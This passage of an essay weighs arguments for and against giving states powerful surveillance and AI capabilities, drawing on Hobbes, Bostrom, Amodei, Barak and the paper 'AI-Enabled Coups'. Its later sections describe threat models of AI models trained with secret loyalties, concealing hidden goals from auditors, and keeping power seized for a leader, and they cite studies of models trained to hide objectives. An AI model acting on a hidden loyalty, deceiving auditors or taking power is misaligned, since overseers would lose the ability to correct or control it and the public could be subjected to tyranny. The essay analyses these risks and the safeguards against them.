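3. No milder means would do.
4. People can trust the state with the capability, or hold it to account for abuses.
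5. So the state should have the capability.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, relied on premises 1 and 2 when he argued for renewing Section 702 in April 2026. According to Newsmax, he pointed to how much the president's daily briefing draws on the programme and said "we cannot allow it to go dark". Premise 2 was the weak premise in the argument for collecting bulk phone records, because the oversight board could not find a case where the records had made a concrete difference.

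Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Sanchez (2011) complains that talk of "balancing" privacy and security leads people to think the two always conflict. An investor with a perfectly balanced portfolio is better off if somebody gives her free shares, even though the gift upsets the balance. Similarly, some measures improve security without reducing privacy. If the NSA had promptly reported the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, for example, people would have been safer from both criminals and spies.

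Chip Roy, a Republican who wanted a warrant rule, complained in the same debate that intelligence officials always warn that people will die. He replied that many Americans had died to protect the Fourth Amendment. His objection could hold even if all four premises are true, because a country may decide that some rights are worth a risk to life. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the extra safety is worth what people give up for it.

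### Hobbes on security and liberty

Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, gave the classic argument for putting security first. In *Leviathan* (1651) he imagined life without a power strong enough to keep the peace. People could do whatever they liked, but nobody would farm, trade or build, because others could take the results by force. This complete liberty would be almost worthless, so people would do better to give up most of it to a sovereign who could protect them. Hobbes accepted that a sovereign might treat his subjects badly, but thought this hardly mattered compared with the miseries of civil war.

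If Hobbes is right, people need security before they can use their liberty. Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, argues on similar grounds that liberty and personal safety cannot be balanced against each other, because safety comes first. She still thinks some restrictions on liberty would go too far.

John Locke objected in 1689 that people would be foolish to escape from polecats and foxes only to let lions devour them. A sovereign with enough power to stop every robber also has enough power to rob everyone. Jeremy Waldron adds in *Safety and security* that to be secure, people must not only survive but also know beforehand that they will be safe, so that they can raise a family or plan a career. A journalist who thinks the police might arrest her over her phone records lacks that assurance, even if no criminal threatens her. On Waldron's definition, surveillance can reduce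 security as well as liberty.

Hobbes explains why people need a state, but his argument gives much less support to extra surveillance in a country that is already mostly peaceful. Anyone who wants a new capability there still has to defend each premise.

### Posner and Vermeule on emergencies

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend premise 4 by arguing that judges would do no better than officials, without assuming that officials are especially virtuous. In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), they argue that in an emergency constitutional rights should give way and power should move from Congress and the courts to the president. On this view a president might misuse the power for political gain, but the benefits to national security justify the risk.

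*Terror in the Balance* (2007) describes a frontier between security and liberty. Until a government reaches the frontier, it can find a policy that improves both. After that, it can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. Extracts published in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) argue that a well-functioning government will already be on the frontier when an emergency begins. They also argue that judges should allow any measure that has a rational basis, because judges know less than officials about the threat.

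Critics reply that frightened officials overestimate the benefits of new powers. Posner and Vermeule answer that fear can also overcome inertia, and that judges get frightened too. In a 2004 reply to fellow law professor Mark Tushnet, they suggest that public support for security measures may come from "a simple recalculation of costs".

Other critics fear a ratchet, in which each emergency expands the state's powers and they never fully shrink back. Posner and Vermeule see no evidence of this in the history of American security policy, and say the theory usually lacks a mechanism. The history of surveillance is mixed, since Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records but has widened Section 702. There is also a plausible mechanism for a ratchet, because politicians risk blame for the next attack if they vote to end a programme, but rarely suffer for renewing one when its improper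 searches stay out of public view.

Their argument depends on a demanding definition of a well-functioning government. Such a government must make no systematic errors, serve the whole population, and be as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to restrict it. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that critics don't refute the trade-off by pointing to policies that fall short of the frontier, because he never claimed that every policy was on it. That is a fair defence of the trade-off, but it weakens the case for deference, because a judge who stops a programme that does nothing for security makes nobody less safe.

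One reason judges and the public know less than officials is that officials keep information from them. *Who Holds the Balance* (Sagar, 2009) argues that people can often deal with the dangers of state secrecy only after the fact, and that the executive's control over secrets can obstruct even that.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much worse threat than terrorism as we know it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because people can't un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

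Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city, and then someone else would have destroyed another. He thinks we were lucky that the bomb turned out to be hard to build.

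According to his hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, in which:

- states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate on the most serious global problems
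- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom contributes to the protective argument mainly by defending premise 3. He argues that censorship would fail because other scientists would rediscover the secret, that governments can't restrict a material as common as glass the way they restrict plutonium, and that the threat of prison doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. He also guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, since some weapons might need only one willing user.

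The remaining option is surveillance. In Bostrom's thought experiment, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs to see them. Other people and AI systems monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 percent of world economic output.

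Bostrom argues that if a government waits until a black ball appears to build the system, it may be too late, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. The government could instead build the system early and leave it mostly unused, although he concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance, but warns readers not to infer that those dangers are small. The paper gives one reason for more surveillance, which is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is, and leaves the overall judgement open. The argument supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, so an agency could not use it to justify watching protesters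 or drug dealers.

The threat is less hypothetical than it was in 2019. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help someone with a general science degree make a biological weapon. But he also cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus. No federal rule required American suppliers to check their orders. Bostrom himself recommends starting with narrow measures, such as controls on DNA suppliers and background checks in some laboratories. A government that has not tried these measures cannot credibly claim that only surveillance of everyone will work.

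### Good intentions

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal agents had not searched a Seattle bootlegger by tapping his phones, because they had not entered his property. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that people should be "most on our guard to protect liberty when the Government's purposes are beneficent". People naturally resist rulers who mean them harm, he thought, but may not notice as well-meaning officials gradually take more power. He was rejecting the idea in premise 4 that a good purpose is a reason to relax. He also wrote that the government might one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without taking them from the drawer. The Court abandoned the *Olmstead* rule in 1967.

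The writer C. S. Lewis went further in his essay *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949). He argued that a tyranny "sincerely exercised for the good of its victims may be the most oppressive". In his view, a robber baron's greed may eventually be satisfied, but people who torment others for their own good have no reason to stop, because their conscience is clear. Lewis was criticising the idea of replacing fixed prison sentences with treatment that would continue until experts considered the offender cured.

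Paternalism means forcing people to do things for their own benefit, as seatbelt laws do. Most surveillance isn't paternalistic. An airport search, for example, protects passengers from one another. John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, accepted that the state may restrict people to prevent harm to others. A defender of wiretapping can therefore fairly say that Lewis's argument against paternalism doesn't apply.

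But part of Lewis's point still applies. Treatment "until cured" has no natural end, and neither does surveillance until the danger has passed, because nobody can show that there will never be another attack. Secrecy can also make surveillance paternalistic. Officials who hide a programme because they expect voters to reject it are deciding for them how much safety they should want.

Honest officials also can't choose who will inherit what they build. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept detailed population registers that included each resident's religion, with no intention of helping anyone persecute Jews. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to help find Jews, and they murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. Historians give other reasons for the high death toll, but good records made the persecution easier. In March 1943,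 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only a fraction of the cards.

Bostrom quotes Sanchez making a similar point about cameras in people's homes. Even if the police switched them on only with a warrant and obeyed the rules for many years, the cameras would still be there when someone worse took over.

Bostrom has two replies. The first is that designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone sees the data, and could limit officials to what they need. The second is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a government from rushing out a worse one in a crisis. Requiring agreement would help most if it were technically impossible to open the data unless all the parties agreed. Safeguards that depend on appointed officials are more fragile, because a president can remove those officials, as Trump did at the privacy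 oversight board.

### Whose liberty, and whose security?

Waldron (2010), in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, mainly attacks the step from the premises to the conclusion. Everyone in an airport queue gives up a little liberty and gets a little safety in return. But suppose a passenger complains about some Muslim men she saw praying before a flight, and the airline removes the men. She may feel safer, but it is the men who have lost liberty. Waldron thinks talk of balancing liberty against security hides this difference, because it treats the population as one person choosing how much liberty to give up for safety.

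Security measures can also make the people who bear their burdens less safe. In July 2005, two weeks after bombers killed 52 people in London, police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom they had mistaken for a terrorist. They were acting under a policy meant to make Londoners safer.

In an earlier article that Meisels discusses, Waldron also challenged premises 2 and 4. He wanted evidence that a restriction would make people safer, since calming an angry public is not enough to justify it. He also argued that the state is always liable to abuse its power.

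In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule reply that majorities are no more likely to mistreat minorities in an emergency than at other times, and that courts are worse at correcting such mistreatment during one. Even if this is true, it does not answer Waldron, because an unfair trade is still unfair if governments also make such trades in peacetime.

Wittes (2016), in *Against A Crude Balance*, observes that people who reject the image of balance often keep using it. Waldron does allow some weighing, since he accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights, though not others, such as the right not to be tortured. He disagrees with the defenders mostly about who bears the burden and how much evidence the state needs.

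Defenders could also answer the complaint by proposing to watch everyone equally. Bulk collection treats everyone alike, as the airport queue does, until an analyst decides whose records to read. Collection under Section 702 is uneven from the start, because Americans with relatives or colleagues abroad are more likely than others to write to a target.

### Catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country faces a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A new surveillance system would halve that risk but add a 0.1 percent yearly chance of lasting tyranny. The country could instead choose a milder measure, such as screening DNA orders, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe by less but add very little risk of tyranny.

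| Choice | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Added yearly risk of tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% |
| Surveillance system | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Milder measure | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.16% |

The country has about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster over 50 years with or without the surveillance system, so the choice depends on which disaster is worse. If *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be and *T* is how bad the tyranny would be, the system is worth having when the reduction in the risk of catastrophe times *C* is greater than the increase in the risk of tyranny times *T*. Here both changes are 0.1 percentage points, so the system is worth having only if *C* is greater than *T*.

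People will disagree about whether a catastrophe would be worse than tyranny. A catastrophe that killed everyone would probably be worse than any tyranny, but a tyranny that nobody could ever remove might be worse than a catastrophe that killed 15 percent of the population and left survivors who could rebuild.

The milder measure is better than doing nothing unless the tyranny is more than five times as bad as the catastrophe. It is better than the surveillance system unless the catastrophe is at least 1.8 times as bad as the tyranny. Someone who compares the system only with doing nothing has skipped premise 3 and may choose the wrong option.

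How long the system lasts also matters. Suppose the threat lasts ten years, until scientists develop a vaccine, but the government keeps the surveillance system for 50. The system then prevents about one percentage point of catastrophe risk and adds about five points of tyranny risk. It would now be justified only if the catastrophe were at least about five times as bad as the tyranny. An expiry date that worked would remove most of this problem, which is one reason the history of emergency powers matters so much to the argument.

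The hardest problem is that nobody knows the real numbers. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2 percent, a country has a 90 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one. If surveillance lowers the risk to 0.1 percent, the chance rises to 95 percent. Fifty quiet years would therefore be almost no evidence that the system worked, though its supporters would probably say it had. Those years would be equally weak evidence that the system was safe from a future tyrant.

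The example also leaves out foreign governments. If a country that refuses the strongest capabilities might fall to a hostile state that has them, refusing them also risks tyranny.

### The argument from rivals

The newest version of the protective argument is that democracies must hold the strongest AI because their rivals will otherwise use it against them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues this in detail. He expects AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and fears that a state without it would be helpless against a state that had it. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. He supports arming democracies with AI because, he says, "I simply don't think there is any other way".

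Amodei doesn't take premise 4 for granted, though. He compares a democracy's AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. AI tools need few people to operate them, so a government could use them to bypass staff who might refuse an illegal order. His rule is to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He thinks autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses but need great care.

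Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) turns this into proposals. Democracies would form a coalition, share AI chips with one another, and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Congress would stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk from brokers. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Anthropic sells AI to American agencies, so Amodei has a commercial interest in equipping them, but the company also risked government business by keeping its limit on domestic surveillance.

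Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, is less willing to accept the premise about the threat. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (March 2026), he predicts that some people will always propose trading freedom for protection against adversaries, and hopes that Americans learned from the Patriot Act and Snowden's disclosures. He points out that the United States still has two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and a larger military budget than China and Russia combined. He adds that Americans have always accepted some danger in return for freedom, as with the constitutional right to bear arms.

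The oceans offer little protection against hackers, as Salt Typhoon's break-ins at American phone companies showed. Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a state with a large lead in AI, because that state might learn to find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. But Barak only needs to show that Americans don't have to give up their privacy to be safe. Better network security and a strong foreign intelligence service would protect Americans from these dangers better than reading ordinary Americans' messages, and Amodei opposes domestic mass surveillance too.

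The American government makes a broader and less detailed claim. In the June 2026 White House order on early access to AI models, President Trump promises to deploy the best technology rapidly "to confront any and all threats to our country", and to enhance "our global AI dominance". He mentions adversaries stealing American technology, but doesn't argue that a rival's progress makes any particular power necessary. The order also has no equivalent of Amodei's exception for uses that would make the United States more like its rivals, and Trump's separate directive to the agencies rules out only surveillance that is unauthorised or already illegal.

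The argument from foreign rivalry is strongest for defending networks, spying on foreign militaries and keeping up in weapons research. It gives little support to mass surveillance at home, because reading Americans' email doesn't make American AI models better than Chinese ones. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 already lets the government wiretap foreign spies inside the United States with a court order.

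Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. If both governments accept it, each will build stronger tools because the other is doing so. Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance might do nothing to stop this kind of race, and could even make it worse. Amodei warns that even a stable balance between the great powers could leave each free to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. Citizens of the country that wins the race would also need protection from their own government.

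## From the precedents to fears about advanced AI

People who fear what governments will do with advanced AI often point to what governments did with earlier tools. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Security agencies with exclusive, secret capabilities misused them or outgrew the limits on them.
2. Advanced AI is a capability of this kind, and a stronger one.
3. So people should expect similar abuses, or worse ones.

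Premise 1 is often stated too strongly. The record supports a narrower premise that agencies often broke or stretched the rules while outsiders could not see what they were doing, and that exposure usually led to tighter rules. GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands* claims that governments "rarely surrender" new tools of control, but the NSA decided to stop collecting internet metadata in bulk, and a law ended the bulk collection of phone records.

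Premise 2 is already partly true. AI has brought a "dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of surveillance, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), and the US government's test for hacking models is classified. But agencies don't have exclusive access to AI, because companies build the models and sell them widely. This matters less than it seems for surveillance, because agencies keep the data to themselves, so a citizen with the same model as the NSA still can't search the NSA's intercepts.

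If the same agencies work under much the same rules, it is reasonable to expect similar abuses, but expecting worse ones requires a further argument. Past abuses ended, often late, because somebody outside the agency found out and had the power to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

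### The people a ruler needs

The usual explanation is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. People had to read letters, guard prisoners, break into networks and obey orders, and they could refuse, leak or strike.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of the Saturday Night Massacre. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the country that something was wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

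If an illegal operation needs *n* people, and each independently has a chance *q* of refusing publicly or leaking, the chance that the operation stays secret is (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is 1 percent, that chance is less than 1 percent for an operation that needs 500 people and about 90 percent for one that needs ten.

Real people don't decide independently. Agencies choose loyal staff, tell each of them only part of the plan and punish leakers. The FBI had run COINTELPRO for 15 years when burglars, rather than its own agents, exposed it by stealing files from an office in Pennsylvania in 1971. Human refusal has therefore been a fairly weak check on secret surveillance. It has worked better against orders to shoot at a crowd or occupy a parliament, because soldiers can see what they are doing.

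Copies of one AI model are even less independent than people, so if one copy would obey an order, the others probably would too. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader with enough computing power could search for a justification that the model accepts. If he tried 1,000 justifications on his generals instead, one of the generals would soon tell somebody.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

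In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote about AI that would be better than the top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. No such system existed when they wrote. They identify three risk factors.

AI workers could be loyal to one leader. A president could get an army that would help him stage a coup without openly asking for one. In one hypothetical scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

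The head of an AI company might also have its AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to later models until the military bought one. Crypto AG is a partial precedent. Its customers trusted its encryption machines for decades while the CIA read their messages. Unlike those machines, which could only leak information, an AI system could act on its secret loyalty.

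Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. Rising costs might drive out competitors, or a government might merge the leading projects into one. AI that does AI research could also let the leader widen its lead. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates this research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates.

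By 2030, the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the company could perform about 10^23 operations a second by then, and estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. The result is very rough because the brain estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

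Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges but didn't give the attackers military forces to command. Once robots have replaced many soldiers, a hacker could disable some of them and command the rest. This would be easier if designers had reused the same software, because a few flaws would then give an attacker access to many machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hacking can give an attacker control of an enemy's weapons, while other kinds of attack can destroy the weapons but not take them over.

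Hacking could also help a traditional coup. Coups often succeed because people believe they have already succeeded. Plotters could break into military communications, or into an AI adviser that most officers use, and use it to tell everyone that resistance is pointless.

The evidence for these fears is uneven. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. One in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 needed only 60 soldiers, and one in Ghana in 1981 needed only ten. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. As evidence that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, they cite experiments in which researchers trained models to conceal their goals. In one test, auditors who could only question a model missed its hidden objective, while auditors with its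 training data found it. Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

The rest is conjecture, including how fast AI will progress, whether armies will rush robots into service and how a coup might unfold in detail. They call the risk "alarmingly high" but don't estimate it or say how many leaders would attempt a coup. The strongest models can now break into hardened test networks on their own, so the part about hacking has become less speculative, but no country has replaced its soldiers with robots.

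A leader who relied on AI for a coup would also risk losing power to it. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that the leader would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI system with aims of its own could then keep the power for itself.

### An easier path than a coup

Davidson and colleagues also discuss backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power, and cite Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples. Backsliding is much closer to the historical precedents than an attack by robots, and it requires less advanced AI.

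Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a leader could have every opponent's taxes, permits and campaign donations examined, and each examination might be lawful. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, which he thinks is already largely possible. Each model might do its job properly without any indication that someone had picked the taxpayer for political reasons, whereas a human auditor who follows the news may notice that all her cases are members of the same party.

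This example is the strongest reason to think that "worse" could come fairly soon, because it combines an old abuse with a much larger workforce and fewer witnesses. It doesn't require a disobedient model or a secret loyalty.

### Were the precedents picked because they went wrong?

If abused surveillance programmes are more likely to become public than others, the known cases will overstate how common abuse is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has run 100 secret programmes and abused 20 of them. If the public learns about half of the abused programmes but only one in 20 of the others, it will know of ten abused programmes and four of the others. About 71 percent of the known programmes will have been abused, compared with 20 percent of all programmes.

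The record can also understate abuse, because some abuses are never discovered. Some of the evidence avoids both problems. Justice Department lawyers reviewed samples of the FBI's Section 702 searches whether or not anyone had complained. They found many violations, mostly careless ones, which became rarer under stricter rules. This gives reason to expect frequent misuse under weak rules, but not to think tyranny is inevitable.

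The selection problem is more serious for estimating the danger than for deciding whether to adopt safeguards. A safeguard can be worth having even if abuse is rare, provided a single case might be impossible to reverse.

### Differences between AI and the older tools

AI capabilities spread. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. At constant prices, training a model that requires $1 billion of computing this year would cost about $111 million in two years. They also count more than 20 groups that have trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before.

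But the newest models cost more each year, so the followers may stay behind the leader. A gap of a year or two would leave plenty of time for misuse, considering that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader would be further ahead in ability for the same gap in time.

The private companies that build advanced AI can refuse to help the government. Telegraph and phone companies could also refuse, but most of them cooperated. The government also has new ways to pressure AI companies, including its role in choosing which firms get powerful models early. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, who warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

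Defenders gain from AI as well. Software makers can find and fix flaws before an agency uses them, and Barak points out that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. Ordinary citizens gain less. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that encryption protects their messages but not their account details and connection records. Barez and colleagues propose giving people tools such as phone software that scrambles faces in real time. But they expect an arms race, and platforms might ban the tools.

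Courts and journalists exposed many of the earlier abuses, and they still can. The Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI to score people's risk of committing welfare fraud. Barez and colleagues report that members of parliament learned about it only after leaks, but in 2020 a court in The Hague halted it for violating the right to private life.

But exposure can take a long time, as with SHAMROCK, which lasted 30 years. Exposure also tends to start with a person who has seen something, and Barak thinks the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Snowden. If AI does most of the work, fewer people will have anything to leak. This seems to me the most troubling difference between AI and the older tools, because it weakens the process that corrected earlier abuses.

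### When the state is too weak

Some writers fear instead that AI will leave the state with too little power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the power of autonomous AI doesn't come from law or the state. As companies such as Palantir move into tax, health and defence departments, they may bypass the state except as a customer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that five companies control the most important models, and that concentrated corporate power can reduce people's control over their lives as much as concentrated state power can.

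Davidson and colleagues describe how a company might outgrow its government without breaking any laws. A company that starts with 1 percent of a country's economy and grows by 50 percent a year, while the rest grows by 3 percent, would be as large as the rest of the economy after about 12 years. It could then buy most of what the government depends on. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of steady 50 percent growth, but governments may not be able to react quickly, because big antitrust cases often take many years.

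Criminals and foreign states are a more familiar danger. The WannaCry attack disrupted English hospitals, and the Salt Typhoon campaign gave Chinese hackers access to American call records. AI systems can also cause harm without a hostile state's involvement. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A government with no experts of its own would have to rely on the developer's explanation of such an incident.

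These are good reasons for a government to have strong AI and people who understand it, but they don't show that one intelligence agency should hold the capability in secret. The government could also have that capability and expertise in a civilian testing body, a court with its own experts and a congressional committee with access to the same models.

Sharing conflicts with security when it makes a dangerous tool easier to steal, so Davidson and colleagues would share different capabilities with different groups. People who secure critical systems would get hacking tools first, and several others would watch how they used them. Advice on political strategy, which is much less dangerous if it spreads, would go to as many people as possible.

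### Safeguards and what they interrupt

| Safeguard | What it interrupts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants for searches | Singling out an American in data collected for another purpose | Not law; several bills |
| Separating testers from users | Delaying a model or a fix so that an agency can keep using a flaw | Not law; three bills would create a civilian regulator |
| Publishing disclosure counts | Stockpiling flaws with no outside scrutiny | Partly law; the public count leaves out flaws the government kept |
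| Access for several branches | One branch having the best AI to itself | Not law; the June order gives early access to executive agencies |
| Logging AI use | Misuse that leaves no witnesses | Required for Section 702 searches for Americans; only partial proposals for AI |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers becoming permanent | In the Section 702 law, but collection continued after it lapsed |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | The loss of people who would refuse | No statute; company rules and some contracts |

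When a warrant is required, an official needs a judge's approval to look someone up. In April 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) listed three rival bills to overhaul Section 702, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act. The House instead passed a version with weaker limits. Under that version, government lawyers would have approved targeted reviews of Americans' information, officials would have sent the intelligence director's office a written reason for each search, and deliberate misuse could have led to five years in prison. The bill failed in the Senate because its supporters had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

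Those limits might have deterred a rogue analyst, but they would have done little to stop an abuse ordered from the top, because the people approving the searches would have worked for the same president. Requiring a warrant would help more, but it would not protect foreigners, and the requirement would have to cover both searches for a name and answers from a model that single out an American.

Separating those who test models from those who use them would remove a conflict of interest at the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order for requiring no unclassified report to Congress and giving no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

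*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations test models. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and under MONITOR every advanced model would need approval before release. None had become law by 4 December, and most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months.

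A civilian regulator would have less reason than the NSA to keep a flaw secret. But the Commerce Secretary also works for the president, so the power to block models could still become a way to punish an unfriendly company. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and giving companies a quick route to court would make that harder.

Disclosure counts are the least burdensome safeguard in the table. The government already reports how many flaws it disclosed, and Congress could also require it to publish how many it kept and for how long, perhaps as a range. If discoveries rose sharply, these totals would show whether the government was disclosing the flaws for repair or stockpiling them, without identifying any particular flaw.

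Giving several branches of government access to capable AI would prevent any one part of the state from having exclusive use of it. Davidson and colleagues want auditors, regulators and legislators from more than one party to have access too. Congress may benefit most from routine uses, such as having a model read thousands of pages of agency records, but it would also need access to those records.

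Logs of AI use could partly replace human witnesses. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing each person's use of AI with their official duties, so that a reviewer might ask why a procurement officer had been researching senators. But reviewing logs afterwards works only if misuse takes many steps, because it can't undo one disastrous order to a weapon. The person under review must also be unable to erase the logs. Barez and colleagues call for records whose integrity outsiders could verify mathematically, and list this among the unsolved research problems.

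Congress has only partly addressed this. The 2026 defence act contains provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The House version of the 2027 act would set up a Defense Department programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Incident reports depend on someone recognising that something went wrong, whereas a log would also record misuse that worked as intended.

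An expiry date forces supporters of a power to win another vote. Section 702 lapsed in June, along with related powers to target Americans abroad, while the older system of individual court orders remained in force (Homeland Security Newswire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026). But existing approvals outlasted the law, so its opponents gained less leverage than the expiry date suggested.

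Supporters can also choose when to hold the vote. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes the push to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives in January. A stronger expiry clause would make the approvals expire on the same day as the law, with a short period to move urgent cases to individual orders.

Models that refuse unlawful orders would be the most direct substitute for soldiers and officials who refuse them. Davidson and colleagues recommend training government AI to follow the law, and more tentatively suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This is harder when the law is unclear, as in a constitutional crisis where a model might have to decide whether to obey the president or a court. If it always deferred to a particular committee, that committee could stage a coup. If it relied on its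 own reading of the law, someone might find a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

American law does little to encourage such refusals. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, it treated Claude's past refusals as part of the evidence of risk. An agency that runs a model on its own computers might also retrain it to stop refusing. A law could require military AI to reject plainly illegal orders and require outsiders to test it after every update. That would leave less to the judgement of the company and the Pentagon.

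Using several suppliers would reduce the damage if one model had a hidden loyalty or had lost its safeguards. President Trump's June directive already requires defence and intelligence agencies to do this. But Davidson and colleagues warn that several contractors may build their weapons with the same company's AI, so one compromised model could affect them all.
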